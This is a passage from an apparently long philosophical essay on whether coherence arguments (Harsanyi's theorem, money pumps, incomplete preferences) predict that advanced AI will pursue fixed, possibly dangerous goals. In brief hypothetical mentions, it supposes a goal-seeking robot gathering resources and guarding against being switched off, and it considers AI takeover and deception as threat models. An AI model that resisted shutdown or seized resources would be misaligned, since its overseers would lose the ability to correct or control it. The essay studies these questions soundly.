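So far we have simply assumed that the AI adds its concerns together. The economist John Harsanyi found conditions under which a coherent agent has to. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, wanted to know how the interests of different people combine into a judgment about what is best overall. His theorem has three assumptions, given here in a slightly stronger form than his:

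- What is better or worse for each person satisfies the four axioms.
- What is better or worse overall satisfies them too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Economists call the last assumption the ex ante Pareto principle. "Ex ante" means that we compare the gambles before anyone knows how they will turn out. Given all three assumptions, the overall utility of an outcome is a weighted sum of its utilities for the individuals.

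*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains why with a two-person example. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so we give bananas a utility of 1 and coconuts 0 for each of them. Suppose an apple has a utility of 0.8 for Ann and a strawberry has a utility of 0.5 for Bob. A judge has to decide how good it is overall for Ann to get an apple and Bob a strawberry.

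The judge also needs a scale, so let a banana each be worth 1 overall and a coconut each 0. Suppose the judge values a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob at 0.6, and the reverse at 0.4.

Consider the outcome where Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut. To Ann, the apple is exactly as good as an 80% chance of a banana and a 20% chance of a coconut. Replacing her apple with that gamble makes no difference to her or to Bob, who gets a coconut either way, so it makes no difference overall. The outcome is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

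To combine the two results, compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Each of them finds the tosses equally good, so the tosses must be equally good overall. If *x* is the value of the apple and the strawberry together,

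½*x* + ½ × 0 = ½ × 0.48 + ½ × 0.2,

which makes *x* equal to 0.68, or 0.6 times Ann's utility plus 0.4 times Bob's.

The example relies on every combination of fruit being possible. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi's original proof used a similar assumption without stating it. Coulhon and Mongin (1989) call that proof faulty. Later proofs don't use the assumption, so the theorem is not in doubt.

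The mathematics also applies if Ann and Bob are two concerns of a single agent, one for paperclips and one for human welfare. If the agent ranks gambles coherently, both overall and by each concern alone, and never goes against a choice that suits both concerns, then its utility function is a weighted sum of the utility functions for the two concerns. Harsanyi's theorem is therefore a coherence result that yields an agent with many concerns.

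The blog post *Harsanyi's trick* applies the theorem to one chooser's concerns to criticize it. Its example is a traveler who cares about how far away a holiday is and how long it lasts. If the distance of a gamble between two holidays is the average of their distances, then an even chance of traveling 10,000 kilometers or none has to be exactly as good as traveling 5,000. Yet most people would say that the second 5,000 kilometers add less than the first. The post concludes that assumptions that each look harmless are very demanding together.

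We can avoid this problem by using the traveler's utility for distance instead of kilometers. That utility could come from the traveler's attitude to gambles, as Ann's did in the fruit example. If the second 5,000 kilometers matter less to the traveler than the first, the utilities will reflect that before we add them up.

The post's other complaint is harder to avoid. In a weighted sum, one concern can't affect how much another matters, as it does when a long holiday is worth more if it is far away. The coin tosses show where the theorem rules this out. One toss always treats Ann and Bob alike, while the other always gives a coconut to just one of them. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the Pareto assumption for gambles. An AI could reject it too. If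 its utility function were *P* × *H*, so that paperclips mattered only when there were people and vice versa, it would satisfy all four axioms and still prefer an even chance of both or neither to a certainty of one without the other. Coherence therefore produces a weighted sum only when combined with the Pareto assumption.

The sign of the weights also depends on the Pareto assumption. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Harsanyi assumed only, in 1955, that two options are equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone, which allows a person's weight to be zero or negative. The stronger version makes every weight positive but doesn't determine its size. The stronger version also can't guarantee that an AI cares about people, because it assumes that every concern on the list already matters, and human welfare isn't on the list for an AI that is indifferent to it. The tie-breaking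 AI satisfies even the stronger version, and its concern becomes a weight only if continuity is also assumed.

Most debate about the theorem is over whether it supports utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) report that the economist Amartya Sen thought it hardly relevant to social ethics, because utilities derived from gambles might not measure well-being. If a person's utility is the square root of their well-being, for example, the sum of utilities is higher when two people have five units each than when one has ten and the other none, although total well-being is the same. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" may not have referred to any precise quantity before decision theory supplied one. We don't need to settle this to describe an AI's preferences, because the weights only have to represent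 what the AI prefers.

### Generous people pass a consistency test

Economists have tested whether people who care about others make consistent choices. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked 176 volunteers from economics courses to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous stranger. Each volunteer did this 8 or 11 times, with different numbers of tokens and different exchange rates. In one task, they had 60 tokens, each worth one point if kept and two points if given away. Each point was worth ten cents, and the experimenters picked one decision at random and paid both people accordingly.

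The test was the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Each choice is taken as evidence that the chooser likes the chosen division at least as much as every other division available at the time, and these preferences are then checked for cycles. Suppose a volunteer has 40 tokens, each worth three points to the volunteer if kept and one point to a stranger if given away. The volunteer keeps 5 and gives away 35, so the volunteer gets 15 points and the stranger gets 35. Next time the values are reversed, and the volunteer keeps 35 and gives away 5, so the volunteer gets 35 points and the stranger gets 15.

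The two choices conflict, though both may look reasonable. In each task, the volunteer could have chosen a division that was better for both people than the one chosen in the other task. Keeping 12 tokens in the first task would have given the volunteer 36 points and the stranger 28, and keeping 28 tokens in the second would have given the volunteer 28 points and the stranger 36. So no utility function that increases with both payoffs could produce both choices.

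Of the 176 volunteers, 158 never violated the axioms that Andreoni and Miller checked. Another 14 had only violations that an infinitesimal change to their choices would fix. Three had serious violations, so more than 98% were consistent or very nearly so. The test was hard to pass by luck. In simulations, 78% of random choosers failed with 8 decisions and 95% with 11.

Consistent volunteers wanted quite different things. Forty always kept everything, and 36 others exactly followed one of two generous rules. Andreoni and Miller then grouped everyone else under whichever of the three patterns was closest to their choices.

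| Pattern of giving | Utility function that fits it | Followed it exactly | Followed it exactly or came closest to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | One's own payoff | 22.7% | 47.2% |
| Make the payoffs equal | The smaller of the two payoffs | 14.2% | 30.4% |
| Give each token to whoever gets more for it | The sum of the two payoffs | 6.2% | 22.4% |

When a token was worth the same to both people, the volunteers gave away about 23% on average. Those who made the payoffs equal are especially relevant to Harsanyi's theorem because they cared about two things and chose consistently, but no weighted sum of the two payoffs leads to an equal split at every exchange rate.

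A few participants were consistently spiteful. In an extra task, 34 volunteers could reduce the value of all the tokens. This cost them money, but it cost the stranger more whenever the stranger was ahead. Eight volunteers reduced the value in at least one round, and Andreoni and Miller could still find well-behaved preferences that fit all the choices of four of them.

The experiment contained no gambles, so it didn't test independence or continuity. We can't tell from it whether these volunteers satisfied all four axioms, let alone whether an AI would. But they didn't have to be selfish, or share the same idea of generosity, to choose consistently.

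### One scale does not mean one value

A utility function puts paperclips and people on the same scale without making utility the only thing the AI values. Decathlon scoring tables similarly convert times and distances into points, but the high jump and the sprint remain different events. The comparison is imperfect because a decathlete may want points, whereas an agent's utility is only our way of recording how much it wants other things. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make a similar point about Harsanyi's theorem. Adding Ann's good directly to Bob's would be as nonsensical as adding lengths to masses, so the theorem adds numbers that represent how each contributes to the overall good.

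Value monists believe that rational choice needs a single value, not just a single scale. Suppose a doctor must either stay with a dying patient or go to her daughter's wedding. Monists argue that to choose for a reason, she must find that one option offers more of something that matters. If the options share no value, neither can offer more, and her choice is arbitrary. Monists conclude that both options must contain different amounts of one value, perhaps happiness. John Stuart Mill argued similarly in *A System of Logic* that if we had several ultimate principles, they could conflict, and we would need a more general principle to choose between them.

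Pluralists, who think there are many basic values, reply that the doctor only needs to rank her options. She can judge that the patient's need matters more tonight without finding an ingredient that both options share. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also starts from a ranking, and the pizza eater didn't have to find a common ingredient in onion and pineapple before preferring one to the other.

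A monist can still fairly ask what justifies the ranking, or why a person should give up this much of one value for that much of another, but monists face the same kind of question. Someone who values only pleasure has to decide how much intensity makes up for how much duration, and can't work that out from the idea of pleasure alone.

Pluralists also appeal to regret. A person who gives up $10 to get $20 has nothing to regret, but the doctor may be right to stay and still regret missing the wedding. Pluralists take this as a sign that she has lost something the better option didn't replace. Monists can answer that we sometimes miss a particular pleasure even after choosing a greater one, so regret seems weaker evidence for pluralism than the difficulty about exchange rates.

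Even if the monists were right, a coherent AI's one value could be human happiness rather than paperclips. That value could also be complicated. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) proposes blending many simpler values into a single final value, meaning one the AI pursues for its own sake.

Other pluralists go further and deny that we can always compare different values. If the doctor finds neither option better but doesn't find them equally good, her preferences violate completeness and no single utility function represents them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to utility functions partly because these functions leave out values that can't be compared. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers hold that rationality doesn't require completeness. Pluralism conflicts with coherence only in this stronger form. It is disputed whether the threat of exploitation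 gives an agent with incomplete preferences a reason to complete them.

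## Which preferences does a money pump put under pressure?

A money pump exploits a cycle of preferences, so it gives an agent a reason to change the preferences in that cycle. The agent may have many other preferences that no trader can profit from. An AI could therefore be inconsistent about many things and still have a concern for people that no money pump can exploit.

### Four factory designs

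Suppose an AI that makes paperclips has to choose among four factory designs. Designs A, B and C leave people alive. Design D produces slightly more paperclips but kills people. The AI cares enough about people to prefer each of A, B and C to D.

The AI compares the three safe designs by how fast it can build them, how cheaply they run and how reliable they are. It prefers whichever design does better on more of these measures.

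| Design | Speed of building | Running cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Second | Worst |
| B | Second | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Second |

An AI can end up with cyclic preferences through a method that seems sensible, such as preferring whichever of two plans is better on at least two of speed, cost and reliability. If A beats B on speed and cost, B beats C on speed and reliability, and C beats A on cost and reliability, the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it holds the plans for A, a trader can charge it 1,000 paperclips each time to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A. The AI then has the plans it started with and 3,000 fewer paperclips.

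No trader can lead the AI around a loop that includes design D. The AI would pay to swap D for another design, but it wouldn't accept a swap back to D, because it likes every other design better.

With four designs there are six pairs to compare, and the AI has a preference about each. A over B, B over C, and C over A lie on the cycle. A over D, B over D, and C over D do not. The AI can break the cycle by reversing just one preference:

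- If it reverses A over B, its ranking becomes B, C, A, D.
- If it reverses B over C, its ranking becomes C, A, B, D.
- If it reverses C over A, its ranking becomes A, B, C, D.

D comes last each time. The AI could rank the safe designs in any other order, or call some of them equally good, and still put D last. A coherent AI might instead rank D first, but moving D up would not stop the losses, because the trader could keep swapping A, B and C until the AI put those three in order.

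The trader above relies on an AI that considers each offer as it comes. Gustafsson describes a pump that works on an agent with the same three preferences even if it knows all the offers in advance. The AI starts with A. The trader will make up to three offers and leave as soon as the AI accepts one. The AI can first pay 1,000 paperclips to keep A, then swap A for B, and finally swap A for C.

The AI reasons backward from the end. If it reached the offer of C, it would accept, because it prefers C to A. Turning down B would therefore get it C, and it prefers B to C, so it would accept B. This means that refusing to pay would get it B. It prefers A to B even after paying 1,000 paperclips, so it pays for plans it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson extends this pump to cycles of any length by adding offers. If the trader added an offer to swap A for D, the AI would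 refuse it.

### How to tell whether a preference lies on a cycle

We can apply the same test to any number of options by drawing an arrow from each option to every option the agent likes less. A preference for X over Y lies on a cycle only if a chain of arrows leads from Y back to X. The AI's preference for A over D isn't on a cycle, because the chain would have to start at D and the AI doesn't prefer D to anything.

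There is always a repair that keeps every preference that isn't part of a cycle. To see why, we can group the options, putting two together if arrows lead from each to the other, directly or through other options. In the factory example, A, B and C form one group and D is alone in another.

An arrow between two members of a group always lies on a cycle, because some path leads back. An arrow from one group to another can't lie on a cycle, because a path back would put both options in the same group. For the same reason, the groups can't form a loop, so if the number of options is finite, at least one group has no arrows coming in from outside. We can put that group at the top and repeat this with the remaining groups. Within each group, we can then rank the options in any order or call them equal.

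The resulting ranking has no cycles and keeps every preference between groups, which are exactly the preferences that were not part of any cycle. Numbering the options from the bottom up gives a utility function for this repaired ranking.

If an agent prefers X to Y but finds both exactly as good as Z, it has no cycle of strict preferences, but no assignment of numbers to the three options can represent its preferences. Gustafsson shows that small charges can turn such ties into preferences and create a cycle, so arrows should run in both directions between tied options. The 2023 post *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* cites a corresponding theorem by Bossert and Suzumura, which states that an agent's preferences can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking exactly when no cycle, including any that passes through ties, contains a strict preference.

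Suppose instead that C produces so few paperclips that the AI prefers D to C, despite the deaths, and its other five preferences stay the same. All six preferences then lie on cycles. For example, the AI prefers A to D, D to C, and C to A. The ranking A, B, D, C would keep A over D, and the ranking D, C, A, B would put the lethal design first. Both are coherent, and the theorem doesn't determine which preferences the AI must change.

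### Inconsistent exchange rates

An AI's concern for people will often show in how much it gives up for them. Let one unit of welfare be one person living well. Suppose the AI gives up a unit of welfare for 5 paperclips when it plans factories, but gives up 500 paperclips for a unit of welfare when it buys safety equipment. A trader who can deal with it in both settings can buy a unit for 5 paperclips and sell it back for 500. Each round leaves the AI with the same amount of welfare and 495 fewer paperclips.

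Economists have a general formula for this kind of loss. In *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024), a shopper buys a bundle of goods *x*<sub>*t*</sub> at prices *p*<sub>*t*</sub> on each of several occasions. On every occasion, a trader sells the shopper that bundle and buys, at the same prices, a bundle that the shopper chose on some other occasion. If *σ*(*t*) is the occasion the second bundle comes from, the trader earns

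Σ *p*<sub>*t*</sub> · (*x*<sub>*t*</sub> − *x*<sub>*σ*(*t*)</sub>).

The trader buys each bundle once and sells it once, so they end with the goods they started with. In our example, the AI goes without the unit when the price is 5 and holds it when the price is 500, so the trader's profit is 5 × (0 − 1) + 500 × (1 − 0) = 495. If no way of matching the occasions gives a profit, all the choices fit a single utility function in which money adds to the value of the goods. The paper suggests using the most a trader could extract to measure how far a shopper's choices are from fitting such a function.

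To be coherent, the AI needs a single exchange rate between welfare and paperclips. That rate may depend on how much welfare and how many paperclips there already are, but this doesn't make the AI here coherent, since the trader keeps bringing it back to the same amount of welfare and its rates don't change. Many different choices of a single rate would stop the loss.

| Paperclips per unit of welfare | Gives up a unit for 5? | Pays 500 for a unit? |
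|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 50 | No | No |
| 1,000 | No | Yes |

Nothing in the argument selects zero. It is tempting to go further and say that the AI's preference for more welfare, other things equal, lies on no cycle and so is safe. That turns out to be false. Suppose the AI has 1,000 paperclips and 11 people are living well:

1. It gives up a unit of welfare for 5 paperclips, which leaves 1,005 paperclips and 10 people.
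2. It does so again, which leaves 1,010 paperclips and 9 people.
3. It pays 500 paperclips for a unit, which leaves 510 paperclips and 10 people.
4. Somebody gives it 490 paperclips, which leaves 1,000 paperclips and 10 people.

The AI preferred the result of each step to what it had before, yet it ends up with the same number of paperclips and one fewer person. Its preference for 11 people over 10 is therefore part of a cycle. Its preference for more paperclips over fewer is also part of a cycle, since a single round of the original pump takes it from 1,000 paperclips to 505 with welfare unchanged. The threat of exploitation gives the AI no more reason to stop caring about people than to stop caring about paperclips, and with a rate of 50 it could keep caring about both.

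The choice of rate could still matter a great deal to people. A coherent AI that settled on 500 paperclips per person harmed would reject a factory that made 100 extra paperclips for each person it harmed, while an equally coherent AI that settled on 5 would build it.

Robert, a hospital administrator in Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, faces a similar demand. He wants to save as many lives as his budget allows. He can buy a liver transplant that saves one child for $1 million, or a dialysis machine that saves three people for $100,000. If he buys the transplant but not the machine, he could save two more people and have $900,000 left over by switching. In general, if no single price per life fits his choices, he could save more people by moving the money around. Yudkowsky allows for exceptions when an option costs more than what remains of the budget.

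Robert's price per life comes from a different source than the AI's exchange rate. He values money only because he could spend it on another patient, while the AI values paperclips for their own sake. But in both cases the concern for people is an assumption.

Robert might also value some lives above others. Suppose he gives up saving eight elderly patients to save two children, and elsewhere gives up saving one child to save two elderly patients. If he makes the first trade once and the second twice, he saves four fewer elderly patients and no more children. To avoid this, he needs to weigh the two groups at a consistent ratio, but that ratio could be one to one or five to one.

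### Pumps built from gambles

The test with arrows treats every option as a single item and ignores what it contains. This is enough to find cycles, but it can miss violations of independence, the axiom about mixing two gambles with a third.

In Gustafsson's example, someone prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. They also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because now they might get nothing either way. These preferences don't form a cycle, so we can assign numbers to the four options that fit both preferences.

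But the numbers can't be expected utilities. If $0 has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of *u*, and $3 million a utility of 1, the first preference requires *u* to be more than ½. The second requires ⅓ to be more than ⅔ × *u*, so *u* has to be less than ½.

To exploit this person, a trader needs a gamble that unfolds in stages. Suppose the person holds a ticket that depends on a die roll. On a roll of one to four, they get a coin toss for $3 million, and on a five or six they get nothing, so the ticket gives them a one-in-three chance of $3 million. Before the roll, the trader asks for $10 to go away. If the person refuses and the die comes up one to four, the trader will offer them $1 million in place of the coin toss.

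The person knows they would accept the $1 million, so refusing to pay the $10 amounts to choosing a two-in-three chance of $1 million. They would rather have a one-in-three chance of $3 million, even at a cost of $10, so they pay. They now have the ticket they started with and $10 less, whatever the die shows.

An AI's concern for people could have the same structure. Suppose it prefers a plan that guarantees people survive to one that makes more paperclips but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Now suppose an asteroid has a 50% chance of destroying the Earth whichever plan the AI picks. Neither plan guarantees survival any longer, so the AI switches to the one with more paperclips, which lowers the chance of survival from 50% to 49.5%.

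This AI cares especially about certainty, as many people do. Independence requires it to choose the same plan with or without the asteroid. It could satisfy the axiom by always choosing the safer plan or by always choosing the one with more paperclips. Here its concern for people does come under pressure, but the axiom doesn't determine which way the AI should change.

The pump with the ticket works only against someone whose preference reverses when the gambles change. Expected utility theory also rules out preferring one gamble to another but becoming indifferent between them once both are mixed with a third. Gustafsson's arguments against that pattern and for transitivity both assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Much of the case for coherence therefore depends on whether an agent must be able to compare every pair of options to avoid being exploited.

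### Preferences with gaps

Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that a money pump can't force an agent to have complete preferences. He distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either one if you add a dollar to it. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none if you add a dollar to the egg. This gap violates completeness, which requires an agent to either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them.

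A trader might try to exploit this gap by offering the album for the egg, then offering the egg back for the album and a dollar. The owner doesn't prefer what they have to what the trader offers in either swap, so they might accept both and end up with the original egg and one dollar less.

But they might also refuse, and Thornley proposes a policy that prevents the loss. The policy is never to choose something that you like less than an option you have already turned down. The owner has already given up the egg for free, so they won't accept the egg minus a dollar, and they keep the album.

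This policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent can foresee its choices. Suppose an agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy rules out B, because the agent prefers A to B. This goes against the agent's preferences only if it also prefers B to C. By transitivity, it would then prefer A to C as well, so both remaining options would be worse than A. An agent that foresaw this choice wouldn't have turned down A. Thornley concludes that an agent with gaps can avoid every pump of this kind if it can foresee the offers and reason backward from them.

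Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump that is meant to force a loss on the egg's owner. The trader makes four offers in turn:

1. Pay $1 and leave with the egg.
2. Pay $2 and leave with the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album and leave.
4. Keep the egg for free, or swap it for the album and pay $1.

At the last offer, the owner might choose either option. One, the album minus $1, is worse than the free album, and neither is better. Gustafsson argues that a careful person would therefore take the free album at the third offer. That makes the second offer a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and the owner might take either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks getting the egg minus $2, with no chance of anything they prefer to the egg minus $1, so they pay $1 to keep an egg they already had.

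Under Thornley's policy, the owner can refuse the first three offers and keep the egg for free. An owner who has turned down the free album won't pay a dollar for it later. Gustafsson objects to policies like this because he thinks options that are gone shouldn't affect a choice. By the last offer, the free album is no longer available, so he sees nothing irrational about buying the album for a dollar.

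Thornley answers that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, while arguments about AI depend on predicting what an AI will do. An AI could remember what it has turned down and follow the policy, whether or not rationality requires it to. That seems right, and it weakens the prediction that advanced AI will have complete preferences. But it doesn't show that a real AI would follow the policy.

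John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies. In it, Wentworth retracts his earlier view that there is nothing wrong with an agent that would never trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy.

An agent that refuses every trade it doesn't strictly prefer can miss out on gains. Suppose an AI prefers a unit of welfare to anything less than 5 paperclips, prefers anything more than 500 paperclips to a unit, and has no preference in between. Someone offers to buy a unit from the AI for 300 paperclips and then sell one back for 200. If the AI considers each offer separately and refuses both, it misses a net gain of 100 paperclips.

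An agent that plans ahead can avoid this mistake. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a rule for choosing among whole plans, and proves that agents who follow it neither accept sure losses nor pass up sure gains. The AI in the example would not refuse both trades, because making both is better than making neither. It might make both trades or only sell the unit, because it has no preference between 300 paperclips and a unit of welfare plus 100 paperclips.

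Other objections concern what the agent knows and remembers. A commenter on Thornley's post pointed out that an agent following the policy might turn down a safe option for a promising gamble, lose the gamble, and then refuse a slightly worse version of the safe option, even though accepting it would now be an improvement. Thornley amended the policy so that it applies only if the agent has learned nothing new since it turned the option down. His argument also assumes that an AI knows in advance what trades it will face, and he conceded that it may not.

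Past choices might also gradually settle the agent's preferences. Every option it turns down restricts what it can choose later, and Thornley accepts that after enough varied decisions it would have to act as if its preferences were complete. He thinks this might take a very long time or never happen. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that, in some situations where the agent doesn't foresee new options, some gaps in its preferences will always remain.

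If Thornley is right, an AI could care about both people and paperclips without having an exchange rate between them. If he is wrong, it has to fill the gaps in its preferences, but by Bossert and Suzumura's theorem it can do so without giving up any preference it already has, as long as none of them lies on a cycle. The AI that has no preference between a unit of welfare and 5 to 500 paperclips could pick any rate in that range. Valuing welfare at zero paperclips would mean giving up its preference for a unit of welfare over 4 paperclips, which filling the gap doesn't require.

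### When a pump would change an agent

So far we have assumed that an agent open to exploitation will do something about it. Gustafsson doesn't assume this, and he doesn't claim that pumps are likely or that consistent preferences are useful. He thinks whether you are rational shouldn't depend on the situation you happen to be in, so for him it is enough that a pump is possible, but a prediction about AI needs more than that.

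In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, four conditions have to hold before the threat of loss would lead an agent to change its own preferences:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of a loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The possibility of loss motivates it to become coherent.
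- It is able to change its preferences.

The factory AI might fail any of these. If it compares designs only two at a time, it may never notice the cycle in its preferences. If it builds one factory and never meets a trader, it may lose nothing from the cycle. An AI could also waste resources without a trader, by repeatedly converting a factory from A to C to B and back to A. But it could avoid this and keep its cyclic preferences by deciding not to convert a factory more than once.

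The condition about motivation is not obviously met. The AI loses 3,000 paperclips on its way around the loop, but it considers each of the three swaps worth the paperclips it gave up. It could conclude that the loss was good, because it got three improvements in exchange. To see the loop as a mistake, it has to give more importance to where it ended up than to the swaps that got it there, which people usually do but an AI might not.

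Other people, such as its developers, could also change the AI's preferences. Grace notes that they would mainly want its preferences to match their own, and that it is less clear they would care about coherence for its own sake.

Changing preferences has drawbacks too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite an argument by Bales that behaving as an expected utility maximizer can take a lot of resources and bring only limited benefits. They also cite a result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that satisfy the axioms. A capable AI might therefore reasonably fix the inconsistencies that harm it most and leave the rest alone. AI Impacts concludes that there is some pressure toward coherence, but for all we know it may often be too weak to matter.

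If the pressure did change an agent, Grace expects it to end up close to where it started, with fewer internal conflicts. Her example is a creature that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. She thinks it is more likely to settle on exactly twelve than to start wanting red squares or a ride on a dolphin. By the same reasoning, an AI that values a unit of welfare at 5 paperclips in one setting and 500 in another would probably settle on a rate between the two. Grace considers this plausible but doesn't prove it, and an AI that changed its preferences for some reason other than avoiding losses might end up somewhere else.

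## Does coherence require a fixed goal about final outcomes?

So far, we have judged the agents in money pumps by what they hold at the end. The pizza eater finishes with the same slice and less money, and the factory AI with the same plans and fewer paperclips, so both seem to have lost something. But an agent might care about what happens along the way, or want different things at different times. The four axioms allow both, because they apply to outcomes without defining what an outcome is. As a result, any behavior can count as coherent.

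### A utility function for a twitching robot

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this freedom to criticize the argument that coherence leads to dangerous AI. Even a robot that lies on the floor and twitches can be described as a perfect utility maximizer. If it can jerk left or right at each of three moments, there are eight possible histories. If it jerks left, then right, then left again, we can give that history a utility of 1 and the other seven a utility of 0. The robot has then achieved the highest utility available.

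The same trick works for a robot that responds to its surroundings. Its behavior follows some rule, however odd, that settles what it does after each possible series of events. Let a history be a complete record of everything the robot observes and does, and let

*U*(history) = 1 if every action in the history follows the rule, and 0 otherwise.

The robot gets a utility of 1 by following its rule, whatever happens around it. Its expected utility is therefore 1, and no other behavior can give it more. Shah's version awards a point for each action that follows the rule. This needs a small change if the robot can stop, because a robot whose rule is to switch itself off at noon could collect more points by staying on. The robot must therefore get no points from its first wrong action onward.

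We can excuse the pizza eater in the same way. Perhaps the eater wanted that exact series of swaps and was happy to pay three cents for it. In Grace's everyday example, a traveler pays an airline to go to Paris and pays again to come home, ending up in the same place with less money. The airline hasn't exploited the traveler, who wanted to spend time in Paris.

Philosophers call this move fine individuation because it treats two outcomes as different whenever anything about them differs. It could make the axioms trivial. If onion pizza at noon and onion pizza at one o'clock are different outcomes, nobody could show that a person's preferences are cyclic just by watching them choose. One remedy is to ask the person whether the difference mattered to them, which means relying on evidence other than their choices.

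Shah argues that if every behavior maximizes some utility function, then we learn nothing about what an AI will do from knowing that it maximizes one. Some behavior is harmless, so we can't infer danger from the theorem alone. He also suggests imagining a universe without chance, where an AI can predict everything. The axioms about gambles wouldn't matter there, and only the requirement of a consistent ranking would remain. An AI could presumably be just as dangerous in that universe as in ours, but it would be very strange if we could predict a takeover from the fact that an agent that prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C.

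The construction also limits the common warning that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function could cause a catastrophe. If the function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, a slight error might only mean giving a 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. The warning makes sense for an AI that has a goal, if that goal is slightly wrong.

A robot that tried to twitch as much as possible would seek spare parts, a reliable power supply and protection from anyone who might switch it off, and Shah agrees that a superintelligent version would be a threat. The robot that merely twitches doesn't seek any of these things. We made up its utility function to fit its behavior, so if it breaks down, the function assigns a utility of 1 to breaking down.

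Shah doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be safe. He thinks people will probably build AIs that pursue goals, but he bases this on what people want from AI and how they train it, not on the theorem.

### Does coherence still push toward goals?

Grace accepts that any behavior could be coherent, but thinks this matters less than it seems to, because coherence can still make some kinds of behavior more likely than others. Also, whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences, not ones an observer could invent for it.

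Her example is a software assistant that signs its owner up for a gym at $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade that adds morning classes and raises the price to $7, and then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a membership that is no better than the first. Suppose the assistant actually wants its owner to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money, but weighs these differently from one offer to the next. It is then wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change, even though an observer could explain its choices by saying that it just likes agreeing to things.

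Grace compares this to two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the chance to talk, and the other is arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second couple to drive off once the argument is over.

Grace thinks that resolving such conflicts usually makes an agent more goal-directed, meaning that it more consistently makes certain outcomes more likely. A company that rotates among three chief executives might expand into textiles one week and cut everything but its main business the next, and would get little done in either direction. She doesn't claim to know how strong this effect is, and notes that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

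Grace and Shah discussed this and found that they agreed about most of it. Shah had been attacking the step from being intelligent to having any goals at all, while Grace had been defending the step from having weak or conflicting goals to pursuing them consistently. So AI Impacts expects some pressure toward goal-directed behavior "given some minimal initial level of goal-directedness". Grace's reply therefore still holds for agents that already want something, but it doesn't imply that they must want a final outcome. For example, an assistant that consistently wanted its owner to enjoy each visit to the gym wouldn't be wasting anything either.

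Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objects that nobody can yet say what this pressure acts on. If an agent's preferences are whatever its behavior reveals, Shah's construction applies and every agent is coherent. If they are something inside the agent, somebody has to explain what that something is. Grace suggests in a note that a preference might be whatever tends to produce actions favoring certain outcomes across many circumstances, but this again defines preferences by behavior.

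Ngo compares utility to health points in a video game. A character dies when its points run out, and we could prove theorems about such games, such as that having more points is always good. The idea of health points has some basis, since real people can also die from too much damage. But an engineer who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about what a liver does. Someone replied that proving doctors should use such points to decide whom to treat first would still be a great advance. Ngo agreed that points could help with triage, but not with understanding or designing the organ.

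He seems right that we lack a good theory of what goals are. That makes it hard to say how far Grace's argument applies to a particular AI, but it doesn't refute the argument. People notice conflicts among their own wishes and try to resolve them without any theory of what a wish is.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez proposes defining a system as having goals if the best way to predict it is to treat it as a utility maximizer. To predict the twitching robot, we could write a one-line program that prints "twitch" over and over. A program that modeled the entire world and found the action that scores best on the robot's made-up utility function would be far longer and predict no better. But working out a chess program's next move from its code by hand would take far too long, so we do better by asking what we would play if we wanted to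 win.

Shah replied that many of his relatives can best predict their laptops by imagining that the laptops want something, but that we shouldn't infer from this that the laptops might take over the world. Fernandez's second version of the definition avoids this problem because it uses the shortest program that predicts the system, regardless of how little the observer knows about computers. But another commenter pointed out that checking whether an AI fits the definition could require working out how it behaves, and by then we might already know whether it would deceive us.

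The definition separates the chess program from the twitching robot, which coherence alone can't do. But while it gives us a test for goals, it gives us no reason to expect that an advanced AI will pass. Fernandez expects most systems smarter than us to pass, but leaves the argument for another occasion.

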